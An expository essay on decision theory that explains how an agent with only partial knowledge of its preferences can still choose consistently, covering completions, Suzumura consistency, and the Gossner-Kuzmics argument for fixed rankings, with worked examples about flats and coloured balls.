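# Consistent Choice with Incomplete Knowledge of One's Own Preferences

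## What it means to know only part of one's preferences

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose among options, and it usually starts with an agent that can compare any two of them. These comparisons are the agent's preferences, and much of the theory describes the choices that follow from them. But agents often have to choose before they know all their preferences. For example, someone may have to accept or refuse a job before working out whether the pay makes up for the move. The question is whether choices made at that stage can still be consistent, as if the agent had known all its preferences from the start.

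Suppose an agent must choose one of four flats, A, B, C and D. A and C are in the same city and are identical except that A has the lower rent. B and D are another such pair in a second city, with B having the lower rent. The agent knows that it likes a lower rent, so it knows that it prefers A to C and B to D. It does not know which city it would rather live in, or how much extra rent it would pay to live there, so it can settle only two of the six possible pairs. It can rule out C and D, but it does not know enough to choose between A and B. If it later faces other choices, with some of the flats gone, it will have to settle more of the open pairs without knowing which flat it prefers.

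### Rankings, menus and choice records

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats preferences as subjective, meaning they belong to a particular agent, and comparative, meaning they rate one option against another. A preference relation collects an agent's comparisons and is built from "at least as good as", written ≽. The agent strictly prefers x to y when x ≽ y holds and y ≽ x does not, and is indifferent between them when both hold. When neither holds, the relation contains no comparison between x and y, which is different from indifference.

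A preference relation is complete if, for every two options x and y, x ≽ y or y ≽ x or both. It is transitive if x ≽ y and y ≽ z imply x ≽ z. A relation with both properties is a ranking. With finitely many options, one can express any ranking as a utility function, which gives each option a number so that the agent prefers x to y exactly when x has the higher number. Only the order of the numbers matters, unless the options are lotteries, which the agent compares by the probability-weighted averages of their outcomes' numbers. If the relation is incomplete, one can still give the preferred option of each comparable pair the higher number, but a higher number no longer implies a preference. For example, giving A a 4 and B a 3 would suggest that the agent with the four flats prefers A to B, when the agent has not compared them.

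A menu is the set of options available in one choice. A choice record lists the menus an agent has faced and what it chose from each. The record is rationalizable if, for at least one ranking, the agent's choice from each menu is exactly what that ranking puts at the top. If the chosen option only had to tie for the top, a ranking that tied all options would make every record rationalizable.

The usual test is the weak axiom of revealed preference, or WARP. If the agent chooses x from a menu that also contains y, WARP forbids it to choose y and reject x from any other menu that contains both. In the encyclopedia's example of a violation, a dinner guest named Erna declines the last apple in the bowl when the alternative is no fruit, but takes the apple when there is also an orange. Erna is only being polite, and because WARP always applies to options under some description, one could restore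 consistency by describing the first option as "taking the last piece of fruit".

If an agent chooses from every menu that can be formed from a finite set of options, those choices satisfy WARP exactly when a ranking produces them. Schenone (2024), in *Disentangling Revealed Preference From Rationalization by a Preference*, credits this standard theorem to Kenneth Arrow and Amartya Sen. The ranking comes from the agent's choices on two-option menus. If these gave a cycle, with A chosen over B, B over C, and C over A, any choice from all three would clash with one of the earlier choices. Picking A, for instance, would clash with having chosen C over A. WARP therefore excludes cycles, and by the same reasoning the choice from any larger menu must be an option that no other option on the menu beats in a pair.

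The theorem requires a record of choices from every menu. A record of only the three pairs in the cycle would satisfy WARP, because no two of those menus share two options, but no ranking would fit it. Partial records therefore require a stricter test than WARP.

One of Schenone's examples resembles the problem of the four flats. A traveller picks Amsterdam over Brussels, is willing to take either city when the only alternative is Korea, is equally willing to take Korea in both cases, and from all three will take Amsterdam or Korea. These choices look sensible, since the traveller never accepts a destination that loses to another one on the menu. But a ranking that tied Korea with both cities would have to tie the cities with each other, and the choices violate WARP because Brussels and Korea are both acceptable when they are the only options, but adding Amsterdam rules out Brussels and not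 Korea. Someone who could compare the two cities but could not place Korea against either might well choose this way.

### Ignorance of a ranking and the absence of one

The agent with the flats has no comparison between A and B to act on. It may have a preference it has not found yet, or it may have none. Sen drew a distinction along these lines, which Gray defines in *Optimization and Maximization*, a set of lecture slides on Sen's theory. Incompleteness is tentative when the decision maker has not yet definitively compared two options, and assertive when the decision maker explicitly denies that they are comparable.

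The encyclopedia classifies incomplete preferences by how they could be completed. Incompleteness is "uniquely resolvable" if there is exactly one way to complete the preferences, typically because the agent already has a complete preference relation and could discover it by observation, introspection or inference. It is multiply resolvable if there are several possible ways and nothing yet determines which, and irresolvable if the agent cannot weigh the considerations against each other. For example, a person may be unable to say whether the destruction of the pyramids at Giza would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda, and more reflection may not help.

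The two classifications do not match exactly. Sen's tentative incompleteness means only that the agent has not finished comparing. Finishing might involve discovering a preference the agent already had or forming one that could have gone the other way. From here on, an agent with partly known preferences is in the uniquely resolvable case because it has a ranking but knows only some of its comparisons. An agent with incomplete preferences has no further comparison to discover.

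A missing comparison differs from a tie because a slight improvement to one option breaks a tie but may not settle a missing comparison. In Gray's example, the options are saving a life, winning a large prize, and winning a slightly larger prize. Someone may prefer the larger prize to the smaller one but be unable to compare either with saving the life. If saving the life and winning the smaller prize were tied, transitivity would rank the larger prize above saving the life, which the person does not accept.

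Whether a ranking exists also affects the value of waiting. Arlegi, Bourgeois-Gironde and Hualde (2020), in *On the aversion to incomplete preferences*, point out that postponing a choice helps only an agent that expects to resolve the comparison before the choice falls due. An agent facing real incomparability doesn't expect this, but neither does an agent that has a ranking and foresees that the relevant information will come too late, so the two can be in the same practical position. Sen (1997), in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, used the term "decisional inescapability" to describe how an agent may have to choose whether or not it has completed its judgement. He proposed choosing any option that no available option beats.

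### What choices can and cannot reveal

An observer who sees only choices has trouble telling these agents apart. *Towards a Positive Economic Theory of Indecisiveness* (Danan 2005) gives the simplest case, in which an indecisive person must choose between x and y. Whichever option that person picks, a person with complete preferences could have picked it too.

Richer data help somewhat, and Danan obtained them by letting people postpone their choice. In an experiment with two sessions, subjects could commit at once to a sure gain or to a lottery with two equally likely gains, or leave the choice for the later session. Committing at once earned a small bonus, so that subjects who were merely indifferent about timing would not postpone. Measured indecisiveness was significantly above zero. But the method depends on the assumption that people are indecisive exactly when they strictly prefer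 to postpone, and Arlegi and colleagues describe people for whom this is false. Someone who finds two options incomparable and expects them to stay that way has no reason to give up a bonus for more time, and so would look decisive in this experiment.

Other methods try to detect indifference. Leonard Savage, a founder of modern decision theory, suggested adding a tiny amount of money to the rejected option. If the agent was indifferent, the addition should reverse the choice. Danan (2006), in *Revealed preference and indifferent selection*, turned this suggestion into a theorem and showed how little one can infer from choices without this test. He imagines an agent who always picks the bundle with the larger total quantity of two goods and breaks ties in favour of the first good. The agent could make the same choices whether it cared about both criteria, only the total, or nothing at all.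 To identify indifference, the theorem assumes that the agent's tastes are complete.

*Indifference or indecisiveness?* presents a weakened form of WARP under which an observer may be able to distinguish a tie from a missing comparison. *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (2021) provides some experimental support for trying to do so. In its experiment, subjects could select several options from each menu. Models of stable preferences that allowed ties and gaps explained the choices of nearly 60% of subjects well, and a model with incomplete preferences was the best explanation for 22% of all subjects.

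All this work separates comparisons the agent can act on from those it cannot, but leaves open why a comparison is missing. Consider one agent that has a full ranking of the four flats but knows only two comparisons, and another whose preferences consist only of those two comparisons. If both apply the same rule to what they can compare, they will make the same choices from every menu. Telling them apart would require evidence beyond these choices, such as what each agent reports about itself or how it responds to new information. Even that evidence can mislead, since an agent that reports a preference after reflection may have formed it while reflecting.

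Some economists would deny that an agent's preferences can differ from its consistent choices. On this behaviourist view, preferences are patterns in choice, and there is no separate ranking behind them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer: "Standard economics does not address mental processes". Some philosophers still defend the view. In *In defence of revealed preference theory*, Thoma (2020) concedes that describing an agent's options requires referring to its mental states, but argues that preference can still be understood in essentially behavioural terms. A behaviourist can make some sense of self-ignorance, as an inability to predict one's own choices. But a behaviourist cannot allow that an agent chooses consistently and still gets its preferences wrong, because whatever it consistently chooses is what it prefers.

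Rubinstein and Salant (2008), in *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference*, reject that identification. They distinguish mental preferences, the agent's attitudes toward the options, from behavioural preferences, the ranking that would reproduce the agent's choices. Their extreme case is a person who knows clearly what brings happiness but behaves so as to minimize it, perhaps because of a bad rule of thumb. A ranking rationalizes these choices, but it is the reverse of what the person wants. They also describe a game in which both players prefer one stable outcome to another, but neither can choose between the two alone, so no choice in the game reveals the preference. The first case is far-fetched, but the argument requires only that it be possible. Choosing in ignorance of one's ranking is a milder version of the same gap, and the problem of the four flats makes sense only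 if behaviour and preference can differ in this way.

### Three standards for a choice record

When an agent knows only part of its preferences, "consistent" can mean three things. A record of its choices is rationalizable if it fits some ranking, faithful if it fits a ranking that respects everything the agent knows about its preferences, and accurate if it fits the agent's true ranking. Because what an agent knows is true, every accurate record is faithful. Every faithful record is also rationalizable, but a rationalizable record need not be faithful, and a faithful one need not be accurate.

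Suppose the agent's true ranking of the flats, from best to worst, is B, D, A, C, because it cares more about living in the second city than about the rent, but it does not know this. The table shows the choices that three fixed orders produce from every menu with at least two options.

| Menu | Order C, D, A, B | Order A, B, C, D | True order B, D, A, C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | A | A | B |
| A, C | C | A | A |
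| A, D | D | A | D |
| B, C | C | B | B |
| B, D | D | B | B |
| C, D | C | C | D |
| A, B, C | C | A | B |
| A, B, D | D | A | B |
| A, C, D | C | A | D |
| B, C, D | C | B | B |
| A, B, C, D | C | A | B |

An agent that follows the order C, D, A, B satisfies WARP, so its record is rationalizable. The record is not faithful, however, because on six of the eleven menus the agent takes a flat when one it knows to be better is available. Its choice matches its true ranking only on the menu of A and D. An agent that follows alphabetical order has a faithful record, because that order never contradicts what the agent knows, but its choices still differ from its true ranking on seven menus.

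A record can be unfaithful even when no single choice in it conflicts with what the agent knows. Suppose the agent chooses D from the menu of A and D, and later C from the menu of B and C. Neither choice passes over a flat that the agent knows to be better, and some rankings, such as D, A, C, B, produce both choices. But together with the agent's knowledge, the choices form a circle: D over A by choice, A over C by knowledge, C over B by choice, and B over D by knowledge. The agent has taken the more expensive flat in the second city over the cheaper one in the first, and then the more expensive flat in the first city over the cheaper one in the second. Whatever its true ranking, at least one of these choices was a mistake, and the agent can work that out without learning anything new about its tastes.

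The standards also differ in who can apply them. An outside observer can check from the record alone whether it is rationalizable. Checking whether it is faithful also requires the agent's knowledge of its preferences, which the agent has. Neither can check whether it is accurate while the ranking remains partly unknown, and an agent that chooses accurately on the open pairs does so by luck. Accuracy does not apply to an agent whose preferences are incomplete in Sen's assertive sense, because there is no true ranking to match. One can still check whether that agent's record fits a ranking that keeps the comparisons it does have, but the agent would need a reason to care about the answer other than hoping to get its preferences right.

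## Writing down what is known and extending it to a full ranking

An agent that knows only some of its preferences can still keep a faithful record if it settles every open pair before its first choice. It writes down the comparisons it knows, builds a ranking that keeps all of them, and takes the top option of that ranking from every menu. A ranking of this kind is a completion of what the agent knows. With finitely many options, the agent can build one in four steps:

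1. List the known comparisons, keeping strict preferences ("A is better than C") apart from weak ones ("A is at least as good as C"). An indifference counts as two weak comparisons, one in each direction.
2. Look for cycles by following chains of comparisons from each option. If a chain leads back to its start and contains a strict preference, the list contradicts itself and needs correcting. If every link is weak, the options in the cycle are tied, and the agent can treat them as one.
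3. Add every comparison that follows by transitivity. The result is the transitive closure of the list.
4. Find an option that no other remaining option is known to match or beat. Put it at the top, remove it, and repeat with the rest.

In *Revealed Convex Preference*, Quah and Tang (2026) record partial knowledge in the same two lists. Separating the lists matters because an agent can know that one option is at least as good as another without knowing whether it is better. For example, an agent that may never own a car knows that a flat with a parking space is at least as good as an otherwise identical flat without one, but doesn't know whether it is better.

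The agent can always carry out the last step, as Bossert and Suzumura (2009) prove for strict preferences in *Consistency, Choice and Rationality*. If the agent starts at any remaining option and keeps moving to one that beats it, then without cycles it never returns to an option it has already visited, so it must end at one that no remaining option beats. The ranking keeps every known comparison because the agent places an option only when no remaining option beats it.

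The agent could skip the third step and still get a completion, but it needs the closure to see what it knows about a particular menu. If it has listed A over B and B over C, and the menu contains only A and C, nothing on the original list applies. *Compatible extensions and consistent closures* (2017) includes a theorem that the closure contains exactly the comparisons on which all completions agree, so the agent cannot derive any further comparisons from its list by logic alone.

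For the four flats, the list has two entries, A over C and B over D, and the closure adds nothing. The agent can remove either A or B first. After A, it can remove B and then C and D in either order, or it can remove C, then B, then D. This gives the rankings ABCD, ABDC and ACBD. Starting with B likewise gives BACD, BADC and BDAC. Six of the 24 strict rankings are therefore completions.

### Szpilrajn's theorem and Suzumura consistency

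Edward Szpilrajn proved in 1930 that any transitive relation made up of strict preferences can be extended to rank every pair of options, while staying transitive and keeping all the original comparisons. This holds for infinite sets of options too, but the proof then relies on the axiom of choice, so it shows that a full ranking exists without showing how to find one. For finite sets, *A Simple Proof of Suzumura's Extension Theorem for Finite Domains With Applications* (Lahiri, 2002) uses that theorem to show that a list of strict preferences fits a ranking without ties if and only if the list has no cycles.

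The agent can settle any single open pair either way. *Single-crossing dominance* (2019) gives this as a corollary: unless a transitive relation already makes b at least as good as a, some completion puts a strictly above b. But the agent can't always settle several pairs independently. The agent with the flats can put D above A, which gives BDAC, or C above B, which gives ACBD, but no completion does both. So after settling one pair, the agent has to update the closure before settling the next.

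If the list includes indifferences, the check for cycles must cover them as well as the strict preferences. Suppose the agent adds that it is indifferent between B and C and between A and D. Its strict preferences are still only A over C and B over D, which form no cycle. But A is better than C, C is as good as B, B is better than D, and D is as good as A, so A would have to be better than itself. *Existence of Richter-Peleg Representation for General Preferences* (Gorno and Monteiro, 2025) gives an example of the same problem with only three options.

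In 1976 the economist Kotaro Suzumura proved that a relation has a completion if and only if it has no cycle that contains a strict preference. A relation with no such cycle is called Suzumura consistent. If a relation does have such a cycle, it has no completion, because a ranking that kept the cycle would put an option above itself. To prove the converse, Bossert and Suzumura take the transitive closure of the relation. The closure could undo a strict preference for x over y only if a chain of comparisons led from y back to x, and consistency rules out such chains. The closure therefore keeps every strict preference, and because it is transitive, a version of Szpilrajn's theorem that allows ties supplies the completion. Gorno and Monteiro show that with countably many options the same condition also guarantees a utility function that respects every comparison in the relation.

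If an agent has a ranking and its list of preferences is true, the list is Suzumura consistent. So if such an agent's list contains a cycle with a strict preference in it, the agent is wrong about at least one of its preferences, but the cycle doesn't show which one. Consistency is weaker evidence, because a consistent list can still contain mistakes.

Taking the transitive closure of an agent's known preferences uncovers preferences it already had if the agent has a full ranking, but can add new ones if its preferences are incomplete. Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, imagines a teacher who knows only a range for each student's scores in maths and English, and treats overlapping ranges as equal. Ann is clearly better than Bob at maths and their English ranges overlap, so the teacher ranks Ann higher. Bob and Carol are each clearly better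 at one subject, so the teacher ranks them equally. Ann's and Carol's ranges overlap in both subjects, and the teacher leaves them unranked. The closure would put Ann above Carol. Bradley argues that the teacher may draw this conclusion but does not have to, and that Suzumura consistency is the right requirement for incomplete preferences.

### Following one completion

Suppose the agent fixes a completion without ties and takes the highest-ranked option from every menu. Its record fits that ranking, so it is rationalizable. The completion keeps everything the agent knew, so the record is also faithful. This works for any menus, in any order, as long as the ranking covers their options.

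The agent must keep the same completion unless it learns something that gives it a reason to revise that completion. An agent that built a new completion for each menu would never take an option it knew was worse than another available one. But its record could still be unfaithful, because one completion might put D above A and the next might put C above B. Ties carry a similar risk. If a completion ties A with B, and the agent takes A when those are the only two flats but B when C is also available, it violates WARP. It can avoid this by breaking all ties with a second fixed order.

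### When the options include lotteries

Some options may be lotteries, such as a housing scheme that assigns the agent A or D with equal probability. Theories of choice between lotteries usually assume the independence axiom, under which mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportions, does not change which of the two the agent prefers. The axiom lets the agent infer more from its list. For example, if A is better than C, then an even chance of A or D is better than an even chance of C or D. The axiom also rules out some completions, such as one that keeps both known comparisons and ranks A above B, but ranks an even chance of B or C above an even chance of A or C.

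An agent can satisfy the axiom by ranking lotteries by the expected value of a utility function. It knows only that this function assigns a higher number to A than to C, and to B than to D. Many utility functions fit that description. If all of them give one lottery a higher expected value than another, the agent knows that it prefers the first.

Robert Aumann began the study of incomplete preferences over lotteries in 1962, and in 2004 Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok published an influential treatment that uses sets of utility functions. Gorno and Monteiro summarize two of the results, which apply to transitive preferences that satisfy independence and a continuity condition. First, there is a single utility function whose expected value respects every strict preference and every indifference. An agent that maximizes it follows a completion that obeys independence. Second, if a menu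 contains all mixtures of some finite set of lotteries, every undominated option on it maximizes the expected value of some such function. Aumann's original version of the second result was false, and he corrected it in 1964 by strengthening the continuity condition.

The list's implications can also be described geometrically. Zaffalon and Miranda (2015), in *Desirability and the birth of incomplete preferences*, represent a preference for one lottery over another by the difference between their probabilities. Any sum or positive multiple of these differences also represents a preference, so they form a convex cone. For the flats, the known differences are A − C and B − D. Their sum is (A + B) − (C + D), so an even chance of A or B is better than an even chance of C or D. But comparing an even chance of A or D with an even chance of B or C requires subtracting one difference from the other,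 so the list leaves this comparison open. The answer depends on whether the lower rent matters more to the agent in the first city or the second.

Even a full ranking of the flats would not determine whether an even chance of A or D is better than an even chance of B or C. If A, B, C and D have utilities of 10, 9, 8 and 0, the first lottery has an expected utility of 5 and the second has 8.5. If the utilities are 10, 4, 3 and 0, the ranking of the flats is the same and the first lottery still has an expected utility of 5, but the second has only 3.5. With lotteries there are infinitely many completions, so the agent can no longer count them to find the probability that it has picked the right one.

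### Completions with added structure

Independence is one of several conditions that an agent might impose on a completion. Each condition leaves fewer completions, so the agent can infer more. Cailloux and Destercke (2017), in *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete*, describe methods that treat a preference as necessary if it holds in every model of a person's preferences that fits the person's statements. In their example, a person scores options on three criteria and prefers (0, 0, 2) to (0, 4, 0). If a score that two options share never affects the comparison between them, the person must also prefer (3, 0, 2) to (3, 4, 0). The comparison between (1, 1, 1) and (0, 2, 2) stays open.

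Quah and Tang study convexity, the condition that a mixture of two options is at least as good as the worse of the two. A mixture can be a combination such as dividing the year between two cities. Suppose an agent knows that it would rather live in either city all year than spend half the year in each. Its list has no cycles, and an ordinary completion can put the split year last. But no convex completion exists, because convexity requires the split year to be at least as good as whichever city the agent likes less.

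Quah and Tang's general test works similarly. For any finite menu, one collects everything that must be at least as good as the menu's worst option, given convexity and the weak comparisons. To pass, the menu must contain at least one option that the agent does not strictly prefer to anything in this collection, because the worst option cannot be better than anything in it. Quah and Tang prove that a convex completion exists exactly when every finite menu passes. If the agent strictly prefers each of 20 options to something else, checking every menu of those options would take about a million tests, but their algorithm needs at most 20.

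These conditions are useful only if the agent's true ranking satisfies them. An agent that wrongly assumes convexity may deduce a false comparison and carry it into its completion.

### Choosing a good completion

There may be no ranking that allows exactly the choices the agent's knowledge allows. Gorno and Monteiro show this with three options, and the four flats are another example. A and B are both undominated when they are the only options, so the ranking would have to tie them. It would have to tie A and D for the same reason. B would then be tied with D, although the agent knows it prefers B to D.

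In *Best Complete Approximations of Preference Relations*, Nishimura and Ok (2023) look for the complete ranking closest to an incomplete preference. For each menu, they compare the options left undominated by the incomplete preference with those the ranking puts at the top, and count how many options appear in only one of the two sets. They add up these counts over all menus, and a ranking with the lowest total is a best complete approximation. Nishimura and Ok prove that such a ranking is always a completion of the original preference, and that no more ties can be added to it while keeping it a completion.

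They also give a simpler way to find it. Each option scores 2ᵏ, where k is the number of options it is at least as good as, including itself, and the best approximation is a completion with the highest total score. For the flats, three completions allow no further ties. One puts A and B tied first, then C and D tied, and scores 16 + 16 + 4 + 4 = 40. Another puts B first, then A and D tied, then C, and scores 16 + 8 + 8 + 2 = 34. The third puts A first, then B and C tied, then D, and scores 34 too.

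One builds the winning ranking by tying all the undominated options, removing them together, and repeating with the rest. Nishimura and Ok call this ranking the canonical completion and identify several cases in which it is the best approximation. For example, if options have grades on two equally long scales, and the agent knows only that higher grades are better, the best approximation ranks the options by the sum of their grades.

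This method is less helpful to an agent that must take exactly one option from each menu, because the agent still has to break the ties. The measure does not help with this, since every completion without ties selects one undominated option from each menu and leaves out the others, so they all have the same total. For the flats, all six such completions have a total of 9, compared with 4 for the canonical completion.

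The best approximation can also depend on the number of inferior options. Suppose the agent knows that one flat is better than each of several others, and cannot compare a newly listed flat with any of these flats. If there are two inferior flats, tying the new flat with the best one is as good an approximation as tying it with the inferior ones. If there are three or more, tying it with the inferior ones is better, although the agent knows no more about the new flat than in the first case.

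### What an arbitrary completion costs

A fixed completion is arbitrary, since the agent has no reason to put A above B rather than B above A. If the record only has to be rationalizable, this does no harm, and any of the 24 strict rankings will do. If the record has to be faithful, the agent must use one of the six completions, but it can use any of them, because all six keep everything it knows.

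The completion the agent fixes may not be its true ranking. If the six completions are equally likely to be true, its choice has a 1/6 chance of being right. This chance shrinks quickly as options are added. With ten flats in five cities, and one known comparison in each city, there are 113,400 strict completions. Even counting completions is difficult in general. Nishimura and Ok cite a proof that the problem is #P-complete, which makes it at least as hard as the NP-complete problems, for which no fast method is known.

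A completion that is not the true ranking can still give the right choice from many menus. If the six completions are equally likely to be the true ranking, an agent that follows ABCD will choose differently from its true ranking on an average of about 3.2 of the eleven menus. The average is the same for ABDC, BACD and BADC, but 4.5 for ACBD and BDAC. The first four, which result from breaking the ties in the canonical completion, do better because they put A above D and B above C, and five of the six possible true rankings agree with each of these comparisons.

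This advantage depends on all six completions being equally likely. If the agent suspects that it cares more about the city than about the rent, its true ranking is probably ACBD or BDAC. If it considers only these two possible, and equally likely, each of the six completions differs from the true ranking on 4.5 menus on average, and only these two could be exactly right.

An agent that doesn't know whether it prefers flat A or flat B has to guess between them, whether or not it fixes a completion. Fixing a completion makes it repeat the same guess. If that guess is wrong, the agent will choose wrongly every time it faces A and B, whereas an agent that tossed a coin each time would be wrong about half the time. If each flat is equally likely to be the preferred one, the expected number of mistakes is the same for both agents. Consistency can still make a fixed ranking worthwhile, even for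 an agent that knows nothing about its preferences.

An agent with incomplete preferences has no true ranking for a completion to get wrong, so the objection is instead that following a completion means acting as if the agent had preferences it lacks. For instance, a completion that covered flats at many different rents would have to settle how much extra rent is worth paying to live in the first city, and the agent may not accept any such figure as its own.

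## Why fix a ranking when nothing is known

*Preferences under Ignorance* (Gossner and Kuzmics, 2015) shows that an agent that knows nothing about its preferences has a reason to follow a ranking if it will later learn how well its choices turned out overall and can then give them up for something else. This is true even though repeating a guess is no more accurate on average than tossing a coin each time.

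In one example, a game show contestant repeatedly receives a basket of balls in different colours and takes one ball from each. A lottery sets the dollar value of each colour only after the last basket. The contestant can then keep the total value of the balls or exchange it for a fixed prize.

### The model

Before making any choices, the agent adopts a choice rule that specifies what it will take from every possible menu. The rule does not have to follow a ranking, so the agent may take a over b, b over c, and c over a. If the rule accepts several options from the same menu, the agent takes each of them equally often.

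Each menu L comes up with a known frequency p(L), and chance assigns a gain to each option. If g(R(L)) is the average gain of the options that rule R accepts from L, the rule's overall average gain is

gₚ(R) = Σ p(L) g(R(L)), summed over all menus.

The agent learns this average but not the gains of the individual options. It then sees the value g′ of an outside option and takes whichever is larger. It aims to choose the rule with the highest expected value of max{u(gₚ(R)), u(g′)}, where u is its utility function for gains.

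Gossner and Kuzmics represent total ignorance by a symmetry condition. If the agent considers some assignment of gains to options possible, it considers every reshuffling of those gains among the options equally likely. The contestant may know that one of three colours will be worth $1 and the others nothing, but has no idea which. So the agent knows that it wants a high gain, but not which options will provide it.

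Suppose there are three colours, a, b and c, exactly one of which will be worth 1. Every basket contains two colours, and the three pairs are equally frequent. A contestant who follows the ranking a, b, c takes a from two thirds of the baskets, b from one third, and never takes c. A contestant who follows the cycle takes each colour from one third of the baskets. The table shows their average gains per ball, with and without an outside option with a certain value of 0.4.

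| Colour worth 1 | Ranking, no outside option | Cycle, no outside option | Ranking, outside option of 0.4 | Cycle, outside option of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0.4 |
| b | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| c | 0 | 1/3 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Average | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.489 | 0.4 |

Without the outside option, the ranking and the cycle have the same expected gain. With that option, the ranking does better because the contestant keeps its good result and replaces the other two, while the cycle never produces a result worth keeping.

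### Why rankings spread the gain most

The equality in the first two columns holds for any rule and any set of menus. Under total ignorance every option has the same expected gain, so the agent's choice from any menu does not affect the expected total. Rules differ only in how much their average gain varies with the random assignment of gains.

This variation depends on how often a rule takes each option overall. Gossner and Kuzmics prove that any rule's frequencies are a weighted average of those of strict rankings, meaning rankings without ties. If a rule's frequencies weren't such an average, one could assign values to the options so that the rule yielded more value than every strict ranking. But whatever the values, a strict ranking that orders the options by value takes the best option from every menu, so no rule can yield more than that ranking. For the three colours, the cycle's frequencies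 are the average of those of the rankings a, b, c; b, c, a; and c, a, b.

An agent could therefore replace the cycle with one of these three rankings, picked at random before the first basket. Whichever colour turns out to be valuable, one ranking earns 2/3, one earns 1/3 and one earns 0. The average is still 1/3, but the results are more spread out, which economists call a mean-preserving spread. The outside option makes the spread valuable because it limits the losses from a bad result without limiting the gains from a good one. If picking a ranking at random is better than the cycle, at least one of the rankings must be better than the cycle.

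The agent has to pick its ranking once and keep it. If it picked a new one before every basket, it would take each colour about equally often in the long run, and the spread would disappear.

The spread helps only if it can affect whether the agent takes the outside option. With the three colours, the ranking's advantage is greatest, at 1/9, when the outside option is worth 1/3. It disappears when the outside option is worth nothing, because no result is worse, and when it is worth 2/3 or more, because none is better. *When Does Extra Risk Strictly Increase an Option's Value?* (Rasmusen 2007) makes the same point about the right to buy a $40 asset for $50. If very low prices and prices just below $50 become more likely, and prices around $40 less likely, the asset is riskier but the right to buy it is worth no more, since the chances of each price above $50 have not changed.

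In another example from Gossner and Kuzmics, two friends start diets without knowing which foods will help, and the less successful one can later copy the other. If both ate an even mixture of foods, they would get the same result, and neither could gain by copying. If there were three foods with the same values and menus as the colours, and the friends followed the rankings a, b, c and b, c, a, the better of their two results would average 5/9 instead of 1/3. But this example doesn't quite fit the model, in which the value of the outside option is independent of the options' gains. Here both results depend on the same foods, and if the friends followed the same ranking, copying would be useless.

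### The theorem

The main theorem assumes that every menu of two or more options comes up at least sometimes, that the options may differ in value, and that the outside option could be worth anything between the lowest and highest possible gains. The agent must also be risk neutral or risk averse. Gossner and Kuzmics then prove two results:

- If the agent is not too risk averse, every optimal rule is a strict ranking. If the menus also treat all options alike, every strict ranking is optimal.
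- If the agent is sufficiently risk averse and the menus treat all options alike, it is optimal to accept every option on every menu, and no strict ranking is optimal.

Menus are symmetric across options if relabelling the options would not change how often any menu comes up. The three-colour example meets this condition, but the menu of all three colours never comes up. When some menus never come up, the first result is slightly weaker, because an optimal rule has to agree with some strict ranking only on the menus that do, but the agent's record is still rationalizable.

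Gossner and Kuzmics wanted to explain a pattern in data on household purchases: each household chooses fairly consistently, but preferences differ widely between households. This is puzzling if preferences evolved. If what people consume affects their survival and reproduction, evolution should favour the same preferences in everyone, and if it doesn't, there seems to be no reason for anyone to be consistent. The theorem provides a possible explanation because, under its conditions, many different rankings can be equally good while every other rule is worse.

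### When risk aversion reverses the result

Suppose the outside option for the three colours is worth only 0.2, and the contestant's utility from a gain of g is −1/g. This contestant is risk averse, since a loss from a low gain lowers utility much more than an equal addition to a high gain raises it. The ranking now leads to 2/3, 1/3 or 0.2, with utilities of −1.5, −3 and −5, which average about −3.17. The cycle always leads to 1/3, with a utility of −3. The cycle is therefore better for this contestant, even though the ranking has a higher expected gain (0.4 versus 1/3).

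With this utility function, the cycle is better whenever the outside option is worth less than 2/9. If the outside option is certain to be worth 0.4, no amount of risk aversion makes the cycle better, because the ranking never yields less than 0.4 and the cycle never yields more. This is why it matters for the second result that the outside option might be worth very little. The more risk averse an agent is, the more it judges a rule by its worst possible result, and a strict ranking's worst result is lower than that of accepting everything.

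If there is no outside option and the menus treat all options alike, accepting everything is optimal for any risk-averse agent, and a risk-neutral agent has no reason to prefer one rule to another. Only a risk-loving agent would have a reason to follow a strict ranking without an outside option.

A cycle can be as safe as accepting everything, because both can spread the agent's choices evenly. Piotrowski and Makowski's *Cat's Dilemma* describes a cat that chose fish over meat, meat over milk, and milk over fish, and so ate a balanced diet. In their model each food contains something the cat needs, so the food it eats least often limits how good its diet can be. But if the three pairs are equally frequent, the cat could also balance its diet by tossing a coin at each choice. More generally, they find that whenever any strategy achieves a balanced diet, a randomized strategy without a cycle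 does too.

The condition that menus treat options alike also matters here. In a two-option example from Gossner and Kuzmics, both *a* and *b* are available a quarter of the time, only *a* is available another quarter, and only *b* is available the other half. An agent who accepts both options whenever possible takes *a* 3/8 of the time and *b* 5/8 of the time. An agent who always takes *a* when it is available takes each option half the time, so a strict ranking is safer in this case.

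The theorem can also be stated in terms of stakes, because multiplying every gain, including the outside option, by the same large number has a similar effect to making the agent more risk averse. A contestant with utility 1 − e⁻ᵍ would prefer the ranking to the cycle when the outside option is worth 0.2, but would prefer the cycle if all the amounts were five times larger. So an agent that doesn't know its preferences may have reason to follow a ranking in small matters and to spread its choices in large ones. This doesn't hold for every utility function. The theorem assumes that the agent's aversion to a gamble of a fixed size stays within certain bounds, however large or small its gains are. The function −1/g violates this assumption, and an agent with that function would make the same choice at any stakes.

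### Which ranking to adopt

If the menus treat all options alike, all rankings are equally good, so the theorem doesn't help the agent pick one. Otherwise, some rankings can be better than others, even though the agent has no idea which options are best.

Gossner and Kuzmics illustrate this with three options, again with one worth 1 and the others worth 0. The menus {a, b} and {a, c} each come up a quarter of the time, {b, c}, {b} and {c} each an eighth, and {a, b, c} and {a} each a sixteenth. The table shows the average gain of three rankings. Swapping b and c in these gives the other three rankings, which have the same gains.

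| Ranking | If a is worth 1 | If b is worth 1 | If c is worth 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 10/16 | 4/16 | 2/16 |
| b, c, a | 1/16 | 9/16 | 6/16 |
| c, a, b | 5/16 | 2/16 | 9/16 |

If the outside option is almost certain to be worth slightly less than 10/16, a risk-neutral agent should adopt a, b, c, because it is the only one of these rankings that can earn more than the outside option. If the outside option is almost certain to be worth 3/32, the agent should adopt b, c, a. The ranking a, b, c always earns more than 3/32, so an agent that followed it would never use the outside option. The ranking b, c, a does badly only if a is the valuable option, and the agent can then take the outside option instead.

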